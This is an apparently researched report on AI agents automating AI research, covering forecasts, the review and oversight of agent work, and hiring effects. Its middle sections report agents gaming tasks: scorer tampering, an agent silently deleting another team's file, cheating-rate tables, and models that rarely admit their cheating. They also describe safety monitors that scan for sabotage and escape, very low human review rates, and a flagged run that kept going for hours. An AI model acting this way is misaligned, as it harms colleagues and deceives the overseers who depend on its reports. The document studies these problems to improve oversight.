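The same curves give dates much closer together here than they did for Anthropic's series. On a straight line, the shorter tasks reach 90% around the end of November 2027 and the longer ones around the end of March 2028. On an S-curve that levels off at 100%, both groups reach 90% in early 2028. The straight line and the S-curve give similar dates because these rates are already near the middle of the range, where an S-curve is almost straight. Only a constant growth rate gives an earlier date, May 2027, and it passes 100% within a month.

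Even a 90% success rate on tasks of up to eight hours would be weak evidence of how agents would do on month-long tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares agents' horizons on benchmarks, meaning the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, with internal records from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best models in September, Naam estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

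The ratio of 133 is probably too high. It uses Naam's figure of 26.7 hours, which Naam calculated by converting general capability scores into horizons. METR later reported a horizon of about the same length, but for a success rate of only 50%. At b = 1, a 50% horizon of 27 hours means an 80% horizon of about seven hours, which is 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes and similar to the ratio for matched models.

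The four published rates allow a rough check on Naam's picture. If the two groups stand for three-hour and six-hour tasks, METR's curve can be fitted to each month:

| OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length agents finish 50% of the time | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Length agents finish 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months but still fast. The 80% horizon barely changed. Both 80% figures come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI reported on, so they could easily be wrong, but the October figure is close to Naam's 12 minutes.

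So agents on real tasks seem to be improving at long jobs faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones. That matters for the agent share because a researcher can leave an agent alone with a task only if it usually succeeds. Naam considers the objection that some delegated tasks may be impossible. If a quarter of requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to satisfy, even a perfect agent couldn't finish 80% of them, and its 80% horizon would stay near zero. Naam also considers that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

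### How the choice of tasks can bias the trend

OpenAI's success rates can rise without agents taking over more of the work. Suppose that in March researchers delegate 40 of every 100 tasks and agents finish 10 of them. By October the researchers have learned which tasks the agents can't do, so they delegate only 20, and the same agents finish the same 10. The success rate has doubled from 25% to 50%, but agents still complete 10% of all tasks.

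Agents can also do more of the work without their success rate rising. Suppose researchers delegate 20 tasks in March and agents finish 10, then delegate 60 in October and agents finish 30. The success rate is 50% in both months, but agents complete three times as many tasks in October.

OpenAI says that researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which resembles the second case. If so, OpenAI's success rates understate how quickly the agent share is growing. But OpenAI groups tasks by estimated length, and within each group researchers could still be learning not to delegate tasks that agents are bound to fail. The bias could therefore go either way, and a count of the tasks researchers kept for themselves would help more in determining its direction than a more accurate success rate.

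Benchmarks have a different bias because their designers need tasks that a program can mark. A rising score therefore measures progress in the part of research where agents improve fastest. Anthropic's index isn't limited to delegated or easily marked tasks, so it would be the best series to extrapolate if it had more published data points.

### OpenAI's target for March 2028

OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. Its September post cites "strong progress" in support of that date but gives no calculation. OpenAI met its previous target, for a research intern, in the month it had set a year earlier. That counts in favour of the new date, although OpenAI both defined the earlier goal and measured the result.

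The date is close to when the straight line and the S-curve reach 90% unaided success on tasks of up to eight hours. This is more a coincidence than a confirmation, because an automated researcher would have to work on problems lasting months, and 90% success on day-long tasks doesn't imply that it could. If a project needs 20 such tasks in a row and nobody corrects any of them, the chance that all 20 succeed is only 12% (0.9^20).

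Pistillo and colleagues write that AI companies expect to complete the handover between 2027 and 2028, citing OpenAI's post. They consider the handover complete when no human directs, reviews or authorises the work. OpenAI's target is weaker because a human would still supervise the work, so the company could meet it in March 2028 while people still set every research priority.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

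The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects a more drastic change sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. They describe this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

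The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which the group took to mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4% in the group's own model, even with the most aggressive settings.

They then used several methods to estimate a date:

| Method | Forecast |
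|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in research speed from each extra point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their productivity gain, at a constant growth rate | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold effect in November | February 2027 |

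Another estimate, from a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, is sometime in 2027, if AI can keep accelerating itself through better software alone.

These forecasts are less independent than they look, because most rely on the same recent burst of progress and two use figures that Anthropic or its staff produced. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates will be too early. METR also wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's pace were really only 1.3 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of that increase, the pace without AI would be 1.06 times the old one, so AI would be multiplying the pace by only 1.2 (1.3 ÷ 1.06). Lifland and colleagues use 1.2 as the value for May 2026, so the acceleration that changed their minds would largely disappear.

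The February 2027 date has another problem. The full model produces many possible histories, and the group kept those that match METR's estimate. In the typical matching history, AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the poor judgement agents showed in the shadow evaluations. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better than the ones in those tests, or the group's model may reproduce the acceleration for the wrong reason, by giving AI good judgement when most of the gain came from cheap engineering and many experiments.

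Lifland and colleagues also used a second condition, that the effect of AI was 1.2-fold in May 2026, which gives later dates because it implies slower growth. They looked for reasons their earlier model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. Their forecast moved by more than a year in three months, after a surprise they can't yet explain, so it could plausibly move as much again in either direction.

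### The case for a longer wait

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan give no date but argue against expecting explosive progress soon. They say companies first have to find out how far they can get by improving measurable scores. If that isn't enough, somebody has to give agents the creativity and judgement they lacked in the shadow evaluations. If that succeeds, something else may become the limit, such as computing power or data from physical experiments.

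The third step is the hardest, because some of those limits may still be unknown, and an extrapolation can't include them. The two researchers give the example of the environments in which models practise tasks during reinforcement learning. Few people knew that high-quality environments were important until reinforcement learning began to work.

But the same reasoning would have predicted a slowdown at almost any point in the last few years, and the time horizon METR measures kept growing. Companies also have far more money and staff to remove a bottleneck than they had in 2024. The argument is a good reason to give later dates substantial weight, but it doesn't rule out 2027, and Kapoor and Narayanan include the word "yet" in their title.

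### What researchers expected in 2024

One earlier forecast can be compared with what has happened since. In 2024, Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about which parts of their work AI would automate over the next five years. All eight expected AI to automate coding and debugging before forming hypotheses and analysing results.

The eight researchers disagreed about how fast automation would progress. Two expected that by 2029 agents would write code and run experiments from a description in ordinary language. Based on how they said they spent their time, this could automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only modest gains, and one of the eight called a 20–50% improvement in productivity an extremely optimistic upper limit. The remaining four were in between, expecting helpful assistants that could rarely automate a task completely.

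So far, automation has roughly followed the predicted order. Agents now write most of the code at Anthropic, while people at OpenAI still set the priorities. The interviewees also anticipated some finer differences. Owen's summary lists monitoring training runs among the easier tasks to automate and improving the performance of large systems among the uncertain ones. Two years later, OpenAI's agents were about three times as likely to succeed alone at monitoring as at writing the code that serves its models.

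Progress was much faster than most of the researchers expected. In 2026 agents were building and running experiments from written requests, roughly what the two most optimistic researchers had predicted for 2029. The supposed upper limit of 50% also looks too low, since the trade-offs OpenAI's staff said they would accept imply a gain of about 70% when measured in headcount.

Other early forecasts were slower still. In a larger survey that Owen cites, over half of AI researchers gave at least even odds that AI could do all of their tasks by 2044, though individual answers ranged from years to centuries. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* said agents might match people on difficult months-long projects "in under a decade". At the current doubling time, the horizon would reach 500 hours, about three months of work, in early 2028.

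The sample is only eight people, and their five years aren't over, but the comparison gives some support to both sides of the dispute. Researchers underestimated how quickly agents would take over engineering, so they may also be underestimating how quickly agents will learn to choose and interpret experiments. But they were right that judgement would stay with humans longest, and the main evidence for rapid change still comes from engineering and other checkable work.

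### What to look for in 2027

Anthropic's next figures could quickly rule out some of the curves. If Claude leads about 90% of the work in February 2027, the steep S-curve is right. A value between 50% and 60% would fit both the straight line and the S-curve with a 60% ceiling. Those two separate only later in the year, with the line at 76% in August and the S-curve still at 60%.

The unaided success rates are more useful for judging OpenAI's target. To stay on either the straight line or the S-curve, agents would need to finish about 76% of two-to-four-hour tasks and between 63% and 74% of four-to-eight-hour tasks by July 2027. Rates near these levels would keep March 2028 plausible, particularly if researchers were also delegating a larger share of their work. That date would be even more plausible if agents began to finish week-long tasks, since the target is about projects at least that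 long.

The AI Futures Project's forecast requires agents' judgement to improve soon. If the forecast is right, then by mid-2027 experts should accept some of the papers agents write in new shadow evaluations, METR's staff should find some evaluations designed by models useful, and at least a small part of Anthropic's work should be fully autonomous. If agents still fail these tests while METR's time horizon passes 100 hours, Kapoor and Narayanan's view becomes much more likely. The hardest result for them to explain would be another large acceleration at an AI company without an improvement in agents' judgement, because it would mean frontier research depends less on open-ended work than they think.

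A lower figure in 2027 could also result from a deliberate slowdown. Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if companies coordinate the pace of AI development. Restrictions can also move work to other models without reducing it much. In August 2026 OpenAI limited where researchers could run its Astra model, and the computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. A company could therefore report that agents lead less of the work on its newest model even though they lead as much as before across the company.

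## Whether people can specify and review the work

The companies aim to leave people with two tasks. People would write the specification, which states the question, the constraints and the standard of success. They would also review the result to check whether it is correct, answers the question and is worth acting on.

### A research brief for one experiment

To hand the whole text-order experiment to an agent, the researcher in the invented project might write this brief:

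| Part of the brief | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A small model that trains on short texts first and long ones later needs less computing to reach a given accuracy than one that trains on the same texts in random order |
| Comparison | Two groups of three models with the same size, texts and settings, which differ only in the order of the texts |
| Metric | The computing each model needs to reach a fixed accuracy on a fixed set of test questions; success is an average saving of at least 5% |
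| Stopping rule | Test one version of short-first training, stop after six runs, and report all six |
| What would count against it | A saving below 5%, or one no larger than the differences between runs of the same recipe |

An agent can follow this brief exactly and still not answer the question. Suppose it finds the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) that works best for short-first training and uses it for both groups. The settings are identical, as the brief requires, but they favour short-first training, so the saving may have nothing to do with the order of the texts.

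The brief also doesn't specify how often to measure accuracy. Accuracy fluctuates during training, so an agent that tests the model every 100 steps will usually see it reach the target sooner than one that tests every 1,000 steps. A hurried person could make either mistake without meaning to cheat.

The stopping rule helps prevent an agent from satisfying the metric by luck. Suppose short-first training saves nothing, and the computing a run needs has a standard deviation of 3.5%. Comparing three runs of each recipe would then show a saving of 5% or more about 4% of the time. If an agent tested 20 versions of short-first training, each with fresh runs of both recipes, at least one would appear to save that much 56% of the time. Without the stopping rule, the agent could report that version and satisfy the metric.

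### How often agents game their tasks

Agents also take shortcuts that no reasonable reading of the instructions allows. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often this happens in 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

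| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences among the top models are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor.

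Even at these low rates, a group that delegated 100 such tasks a day would get about one gamed result a day from Astra and four from Fable 5.2, without knowing which ones. Gray Swan wrote its scenarios to detect cheating, so the rate in everyday research could be lower. It could also be higher on long projects, which give an agent more chances to take a shortcut.

The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in every model it checked. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from the institute's cybersecurity tests, such as 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, over 475 runs each. Those models are older than the best in Gray Swan's table. When the institute asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious, they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, so a researcher can't rely on an agent's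 account of how it got a result.

Stricter instructions help reduce cheating by AI models. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the cheating rate across 22 models fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when explicit prohibitions and warnings were added to cybersecurity tasks.

### Why the brief changes after the first results

The researcher can't know how many runs she needs until she has seen some. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 5% saving, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, she needs about six runs of each recipe if the standard deviation between runs is 3.5%, but only two if it is 2%. She guessed three before anyone had measured the variation.

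The first results can also raise a question she never thought of. For example, the short-first models might do better on short test questions but worse on long documents. Whether that counts as a success depends on what the company wants the model for. She could have covered this case in the brief, but only by also covering hundreds of others that never came up.

Scientists who use agents to build software seem to work in this gradual way. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) is a field report on eight projects, most of them in the life sciences. The contributors usually broke a broad goal into smaller changes and used intermediate tests to decide what to ask for next. Agents often produced a first version quickly, but unusual cases and small numerical differences took much longer to handle.

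If AI research works the same way, people will have to keep setting the objective throughout a project. Agents could take over some of this work by running a small pilot and proposing a revised brief. But in the shadow evaluations, where agents had to answer the questions of unpublished papers, changing course after a bad result was one of the things they did worst.

### Eighty-four minutes per agent-workday

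In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. A researcher who spent her whole day specifying and checking that work would have had 155 minutes for each agent-workday (480 ÷ 3.1). At the later figure of 5.7, she would have 84 minutes, or 42 if she spent half her day on meetings and her own thinking. She wouldn't get 5.7 separate results a day, though, because the count includes subagents and parallel work, as Jungco points out.

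Whether 84 minutes is enough depends on the work. In that time, the researcher could probably check the text-order experiment by reading the sorting program, counting the texts in each group and looking at the six training curves. An open-ended project takes longer to check. In the shadow evaluations, reading the agents' logs from five runs took over a hundred hours. If every run had lasted the full six days, that would be at least 67 minutes for each of 90 agent-workdays. Some runs were shorter, so the actual time per workday was higher, even without counting the time graders spent on the papers.

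The volume of code creates a similar problem. After Anthropic's eightfold increase in code, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' work would need the whole working day to review it all at the same speed. Anthropic predicted that human review would become the bottleneck if people couldn't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

### What happened to review when output doubled

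*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. Output meant the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

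Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. He et al. attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI, and can't tell how much of the rest AI caused. The changes also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

Because more people were also contributing code, the company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled, and the company handed much of the reviewing to AI:

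| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| With a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total after the change. For every 100 pull requests before it, there were 310 afterward. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, and the number no person had reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

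Most reassuringly, the share of changes developers later had to reverse didn't rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. see these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage, because neither measure covers unnoticed defects or code that has become harder to maintain.

That limitation is more serious in research. Bad code in a product often breaks something and a customer complains, but a faulty experiment can run without errors. When the sorter in the invented project discarded the longest texts, nothing crashed, and the result looked like a modest success. A research group could therefore have a low rate of reversed changes and still often reach wrong conclusions.

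*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. The rate was far lower for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. Part of the decline could be because the code had fewer problems, but reviewers probably also had less time for each change because the projects were growing so fast.

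### Checking against a known answer

In OpenAI's field report, contributors say their work has moved from writing code to verifying it. Agents handled well-defined requests effectively but couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically valid, and they often expressed confidence in work that contained clear errors. The teams wrote these accounts themselves after the work was done, and the company that sells the agent published them, so the complaints are more credible than the praise.

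The best checks used an external reference. A team could require the new program to give output identical to an established one's, or test it on simulated data with a known answer. These checks work well when an agent modernises an existing tool. A new research finding has no earlier version to compare it with, but the researcher can still test the procedure. In the text-order project, she could ask the agent to compare two groups that both use random order. A saving of 5% in that comparison would show that something is wrong with the analysis.

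Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes a growing imbalance across the sciences, in which agents have made ideas easy to generate but testing them is still slow and expensive. In one example, the microbiologist José Penadés described an unpublished problem to the AI system Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the top one matched what his team had spent most of a decade establishing. Penadés could recognise the right answer among five plausible hypotheses only because his team had already done the experiments.

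Mathematics is the main exception, because an agent can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Even there, Thang Luong, who led the company's work on an AI system for proofs, expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing results faster than people can absorb them. A colleague, Alex Davies, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide which questions are worth pursuing.

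Results in AI research are easier to check than those in biology but harder to check than those in mathematics. Another agent can repeat a small experiment overnight, but a computer can't prove that a training method will work in a much larger model. If agents propose ten methods for every one a company can afford to test at that size, people have to choose among them on incomplete evidence.

### How much agent activity people see

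AI companies have published almost nothing on how often people check the quality of agents' research. The available figures cover safety monitoring, in which other AI models scan agents' activity for signs of sabotage, attempts to escape restrictions and similar behaviour, then pass some cases to people.

Pistillo and colleagues calculated rates of human review from the companies' own reports. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions went on to human review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in a thousand, and people read about 50 of those. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most one in a million for this purpose.

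People presumably see more than a millionth of the agents' work, because a researcher who asks an agent for an experiment probably reads at least its summary, and these figures don't count that. The monitors also try to pick out the most worrying transcripts, and reading 50 well-chosen ones may be more useful than reading 50,000 at random.

Human review of what the monitors flag works only if the monitors flag the right things. If they catch 90% of serious problems and people read only what the monitors pass on, people can't find the other 10%, however careful they are. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate the human review step or the AI summaries given to reviewers. Its published figures also cover only its most-used internal platform.

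Even after a monitor catches a problem, an agent may keep running for hours. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

The only evidence on the quality of the work is remarks by staff. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, says there is no real choice but to have a second copy of Astra read what the first one wrote, and that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. Two people's remarks can't establish how common this is, but they fit what happened at the company He and colleagues studied.

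### What each kind of check would find

Since people can't read everything, companies need other ways to check agents' work. The main options are automatic checks, having another agent repeat the work, spot checks by people, and AI reviewers. Here is how each would probably deal with three faults in the text-order project:

| Fault | Automatic check | Repetition by another agent | Spot check by a person | AI reviewer |
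|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sorter drops the longest texts | Finds it if somebody thought to count the texts | Finds it if the agent writes its own sorter | Finds it if the person picks this project and reads the code | Probably finds it if it reads the code |
| The agent tried 20 versions and reported the best | Misses it unless a log counts the runs | Finds it, because the saving shrinks in new runs | Finds it if the person picks this project and reads the logs | Probably finds it if it reads the logs |
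| The saving exists only in small models | Misses it | Misses it if the models are the same size | An experienced person may suspect it | May mention it among many lesser objections |

Automatic checks take little enough effort to run on everything, and a formal proof guarantees that the conclusion follows, but it may prove the wrong statement. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in research, similarly warns that generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm. Automatic checks can test only what somebody thought to specify, so they miss whatever the specification leaves out.

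Repeating an experiment catches results that came from luck. Agents on the shared server described earlier were good at this when they could run each other's code. But an agent that recomputes a result from the same files will reproduce any mistakes in them. To catch those mistakes, it has to start again from the brief, which can take as much work as the original experiment. Two agents may also make the same mistake. If each independently misreads a brief 20% of the time, both will misread it 4% of the time. If they are copies of one model and misread the same sentence, the figure could be close to 20%.

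Spot checks work better for judging a whole organisation than for finding a particular fault. Bodkin and colleagues propose a spot check called a comprehension audit. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training recipe, and the people responsible have to explain it without AI help, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. They must thoroughly understand the design and what the code does, and have a good grasp of the findings. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does when nobody in the field could. If they fail, work on that piece and any release that depends on it must stop until they understand it.

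If nobody properly understands 30% of the work at a company, ten random audits have a 97% chance of finding at least one such case. If the figure is only 1%, the chance is about 10%. So audits can reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but they are a poor way to find a rare, serious error. A team can also understand its experiment perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion. The strongest argument for audits may be that they improve unaudited work, because people check more carefully when they expect to have to explain themselves. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more checking.

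AI reviewers are the only readers that can keep up with the volume. Experience on the shared server showed that they review much better when they can read the code and data than when they see only the finished text. Kong and colleagues add that automated reviews can be lenient or open to manipulation. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the agent whose work it reviews, particularly if both run on the same model.

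Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring how well all these layers work together by planting flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airports do something similar by adding fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. The companies have begun to test their AI monitors this way, but no one has published such a test of the human reviewers behind them. It would probably overstate how well reviewers normally perform, since people pay more attention when they suspect a test.

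A company could also measure how well its research is reviewed by planting flaws, such as a data leak in one experiment and an unfair comparison in another, and checking whether anyone objects before the results influence a decision. It would be harder to plant a bad research question, because experts might not agree that it was bad.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues describe the overall problem as an oversight gap:

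oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Oversight here means both understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. By this definition, a person who approves a change without understanding it provides almost no oversight. The oversight a company could achieve is also distinct from what it does achieve, because a company with enough skilled reviewers may still skip reviews to save time or money.

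Agents produce more experiments and code for people to check, and if progress speeds up, each decision may have larger consequences. More capable agents may make fewer mistakes, but if they make half as many errors per change and produce three times as many changes, the total number of errors still rises by half.

Agents free up time that people could spend on review. They also leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that employees wouldn't accept. But a company that needs fewer researchers may keep fewer people who could review the work, and agents' results may become harder to understand.

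The gap is hard to measure because its size depends on what counts as review. At the software company He and colleagues studied, the number of changes that no person had reviewed rose about ninefold, so the gap grew if only human review counts. But the share of changes with an AI review rose from 19% to 84%, so the gap may have shrunk if an AI review is as good as a human one. The rate of reversed changes stayed steady, which is some evidence that AI review is as good, at least for software, but there is no comparable evidence for research conclusions.

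### Whether people can judge work they no longer do

Chan and colleagues also suggest that researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge similarly argued that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because the people in charge get out of practice.

The most direct evidence comes from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues summarise. Developers learned a programming library that was new to them, some with AI and some without. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, which are skills a reviewer needs. They also weren't significantly faster on average. But the experiments tested how people learn a new skill, so they don't directly address the worry that senior researchers will lose skills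 they already have.

He and colleagues cite mixed evidence from other software studies. One study found that AI assistance weakened developers' understanding of their code and their sense of owning it. In another, a controlled experiment, developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it.

People may not need every skill they used to have. Most programmers can't write assembly language, the low-level instructions that a processor carries out, but they can still tell whether their programs work. Chan and colleagues use this comparison to argue that better tools can let people oversee more complex systems. The comparison holds only if the tools are dependable. Programmers can ignore assembly because compilers, the programs that produce it, very rarely make mistakes. Agents that cheat in even 1% of runs are far less reliable, so their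 supervisors still need to be able to check the underlying work.

However, knowing the subject may matter more than knowing how to code. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, people outside software occupations succeeded nearly as often as programmers, and knowing the subject helped much more than having a software occupation. A researcher who no longer reads code could still ask whether both groups of models trained on the same texts. But if she learned to ask that by once writing a faulty sorter herself, researchers who never write code may not learn to ask it.

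No published study has followed experienced researchers to see whether they get worse at spotting flawed experiments after they stop running their own. Agents took over most of the coding at the leading companies only recently, and the people supervising them learned the work before then, so a slow loss of skill might not show up for years.

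## What the arrangement would mean for researchers' jobs, training and credit

The researchers who now supervise agents learned to judge experiments by running them. If agents run the experiments, newcomers will have to learn this some other way, and companies may need a different number of researchers.

### Cheaper execution and the demand for researchers

Agents make good judgement more valuable, because each decision can start more work, but they also reduce the human work in each project. In the invented project about the order of training texts, suppose an experienced researcher does the 25 hours of deciding and designing, and a junior colleague does the other 75. If agents take over the building, the running and half of the analysis, the junior colleague has 12.5 hours of work left.

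| | Experienced researcher's hours | Junior's hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 projects without agents | 250 | 750 |
| 10 projects with agents | 250 | 125 |
| 20 projects with agents | 500 | 250 |
| 60 projects with agents | 1,500 | 750 |

If the company doubles its research, it needs twice as many hours from its experienced researchers and a third as many from its juniors. To keep the juniors as busy as before, it would have to run six times as many projects. The table leaves out the time people spend checking the agents' work. If juniors spent 12.5 hours per project on that checking, three times as many projects would be enough to keep them as busy.

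More projects also need more chips. Suppose a project without agents takes 100 hours of human time at $150 an hour and $15,000 of computing, for a total of $30,000. With agents, it takes 50 hours of human time, including supervision, $2,500 of agent use and the same computing, for a total of $25,000. A laboratory with $3 million can then run 120 projects instead of 100, but needs only 6,000 hours of human work instead of 10,000. To keep all its researchers busy, it would have to raise its budget to $5 million. Cheaper execution is therefore most likely to eliminate jobs where budgets are fixed, and least likely to do so where they are growing quickly, as at the leading AI companies.

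Staff at Anthropic say that judgement is becoming more valuable. Jack Clark, one of its founders, said the company was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Such people used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work. The company's economist Peter McCrory said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude can produce an overview of research in minutes, but that the overview's value depends on whether the user has the expertise to evaluate it.

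### Junior hiring at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce, has the most detailed hiring data. Since early 2025, juniors' share of new technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, and their share of all technical staff has fallen from 21% to 14%. Postings for juniors have fallen "particularly sharply since December 2025", according to a passage from the study quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026).

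These figures are shares, and Anthropic tripled in size over the past year while its technical workforce kept growing, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. If Anthropic now hires three times as many technical people a year as it did in early 2025, it hires the same number of juniors as before (27 out of 100 then, 27 out of 300 now). If its technical staff grew from 100 to 300, the number of juniors doubled from 21 to 42. Promotions also lower the junior share of staff without anyone losing a job. So the figures show that Anthropic's growth has mostly been in experienced staff, but not that fewer juniors work there.

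Even so, fewer junior people were probably hired than would have been without agents. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they had hired fewer people because of AI. The machine-learning figure is the closest available to a figure for researchers. But the managers had to imagine how many people they would have hired otherwise, which is as hard as estimating how much time an agent has saved.

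华尔街见闻 also reports that demand changed especially sharply for performance engineers, who make code run faster. One interviewee said the change happened almost overnight. This is plausible, because Claude reached a 52-fold speed-up on this kind of work in Anthropic's own test.

Demand for the remaining work grew at the same time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that engineers' code commits rose fivefold in six months. The company still kept adding technical staff, evidently because it wanted far more code than its existing engineers could have written by hand. A company that needed less software might have cut staff after the same gain.

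Anthropic's interviewers also began to give more attention to autonomy and judgement in their written assessments of technical applicants, and relatively less to expertise in a particular field.

There are two reasons to be careful with this study. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed by *The Guardian* questioned Anthropic's motives and the study's framing, because the company was preparing to list on the stock market. A company that sells agents gains if investors believe that agents replace labour. The study also covers technical staff in general, and research may be changing faster than the rest of the company. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, agents that staff ran interactively worked 19 hours for every hour of human work in research, against 6 across Anthropic.

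A shortage of junior jobs could also have causes other than AI. Dataconomy reports that the investment firm SignalFire attributes much of the decline at technology companies to the end of low interest rates. Companies hired too many people while rates were low in 2020–2022 and then had to cut back. This explanation fits the industry as a whole better than it fits Anthropic, which has been expanding rapidly.

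### Other companies and the missing numbers

OpenAI has been growing too, and planned to increase its staff from about 4,500 to about 8,000 by the end of 2026, with some of the new jobs in research, according to People Matters' *OpenAI to grow workforce by nearly 80% in 2026* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. But *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up only 7% of open roles at OpenAI and 12% at Anthropic in March, while sales and related work made up 28% and 31%.

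OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, of which about 50 were in research. One posting can lead to ten hires or none, so the company may have planned to hire many more or fewer than 50 researchers. Research's low share of openings may only mean that the sales team is growing faster.

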